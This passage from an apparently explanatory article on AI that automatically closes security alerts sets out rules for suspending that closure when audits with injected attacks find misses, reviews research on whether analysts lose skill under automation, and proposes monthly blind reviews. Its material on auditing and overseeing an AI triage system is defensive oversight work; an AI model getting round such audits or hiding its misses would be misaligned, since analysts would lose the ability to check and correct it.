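| 12 or more misses among 60 injected attacks | All automatic closure |
| Most injected attacks of one kind missed | Closure of the types of alert that this attack raises |
| A new model, prompt or source of context | All automatic closure, until the system passes the fixed set again |
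| An audit that nobody carried out | All automatic closure, until somebody does |

The first rule will sometimes be too strict. Finding one missed attack in a sample of 300 gives an estimate of 31, although the worked example has only 10. But triggering the rule unnecessarily leads to some extra reviews, whereas continuing to close alerts could lead to a breach.

A suspension also returns thousands of alerts to the analysts, who need to be able to triage them.

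### Do analysts lose their skill?

Analysts who no longer see routine alerts may become worse at judging them. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, warned that automated systems depend on supervision by former manual operators, whose skills later generations won't have. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this argument to security work and adds that automating entry-level tasks may remove the training that produces experienced staff. It does not measure these effects.

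In Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025), Pete Shoard, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, predicts that 75% of SOC teams will see their basic analysis skills erode by 2030. The article gives no data to support this forecast.

The closest evidence from security comes from a study of students, *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which analysed six years of results from Carnegie Mellon University's online security competitions. Students who returned once AI tools were common improved only about half as fast as earlier returning students. But new entrants were better prepared than any previous group, which may have left them less room to improve. The data can't separate a loss of skill from a change in who returned. Kearns and colleagues also work for the institute that runs the competitions and offers its platform as part of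 the solution.

Randomised trials outside security have found short-term effects of AI assistance on unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some of them an AI assistant, then removed it without warning. In the larger of two experiments, with 585 people, the assisted group solved 71% of the last three problems and the control group solved 77%. People who had mostly asked the assistant for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, although they chose how to use it. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the trial shows that assistance can displace practice but doesn't show that professionals lose skills they already have.

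The best evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, and it is conflicting. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues followed experienced doctors after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that when these doctors worked without the AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed, and other measures of detection did not fall significantly.

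In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) compared 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations, respectively. The researchers detected no loss of skill in these doctors or the other seven, but the sample is too small to be conclusive. The uncertainty interval for the experienced group allows a fall from 28% to about 23%.

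Automatic closure could have a larger effect than either study suggests, because those doctors kept examining patients, whereas analysts would stop seeing the closed alerts and become less familiar with what is normal on their network. But the remaining alerts would include a higher share of real attacks, and in the 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, people who trained on a higher share of real alarms became better at recognising them. No study has measured which effect is stronger in a SOC.

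A SOC can measure analysts' unaided skill by having them judge some alerts without the AI every month. Their assisted results are no substitute. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which assisted results overestimated how well people later did on their own.

Exercises may help preserve the skill. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026), in *Toss If Perishable*, had 25 students investigate staged incidents without SOC tools or a playbook. In the first of two scenarios, they had to ask a researcher for each set of logs and explain why they wanted it. The study describes how trainees reason but doesn't test whether the skill lasts.

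The audit itself probably takes the least time of these practices. If 20 analysts share 300 blind reviews a month, each spends two and a half hours a month on ordinary closed alerts. Mixing in a few injected attacks will show whether the team can still tell attacks from harmless alerts.
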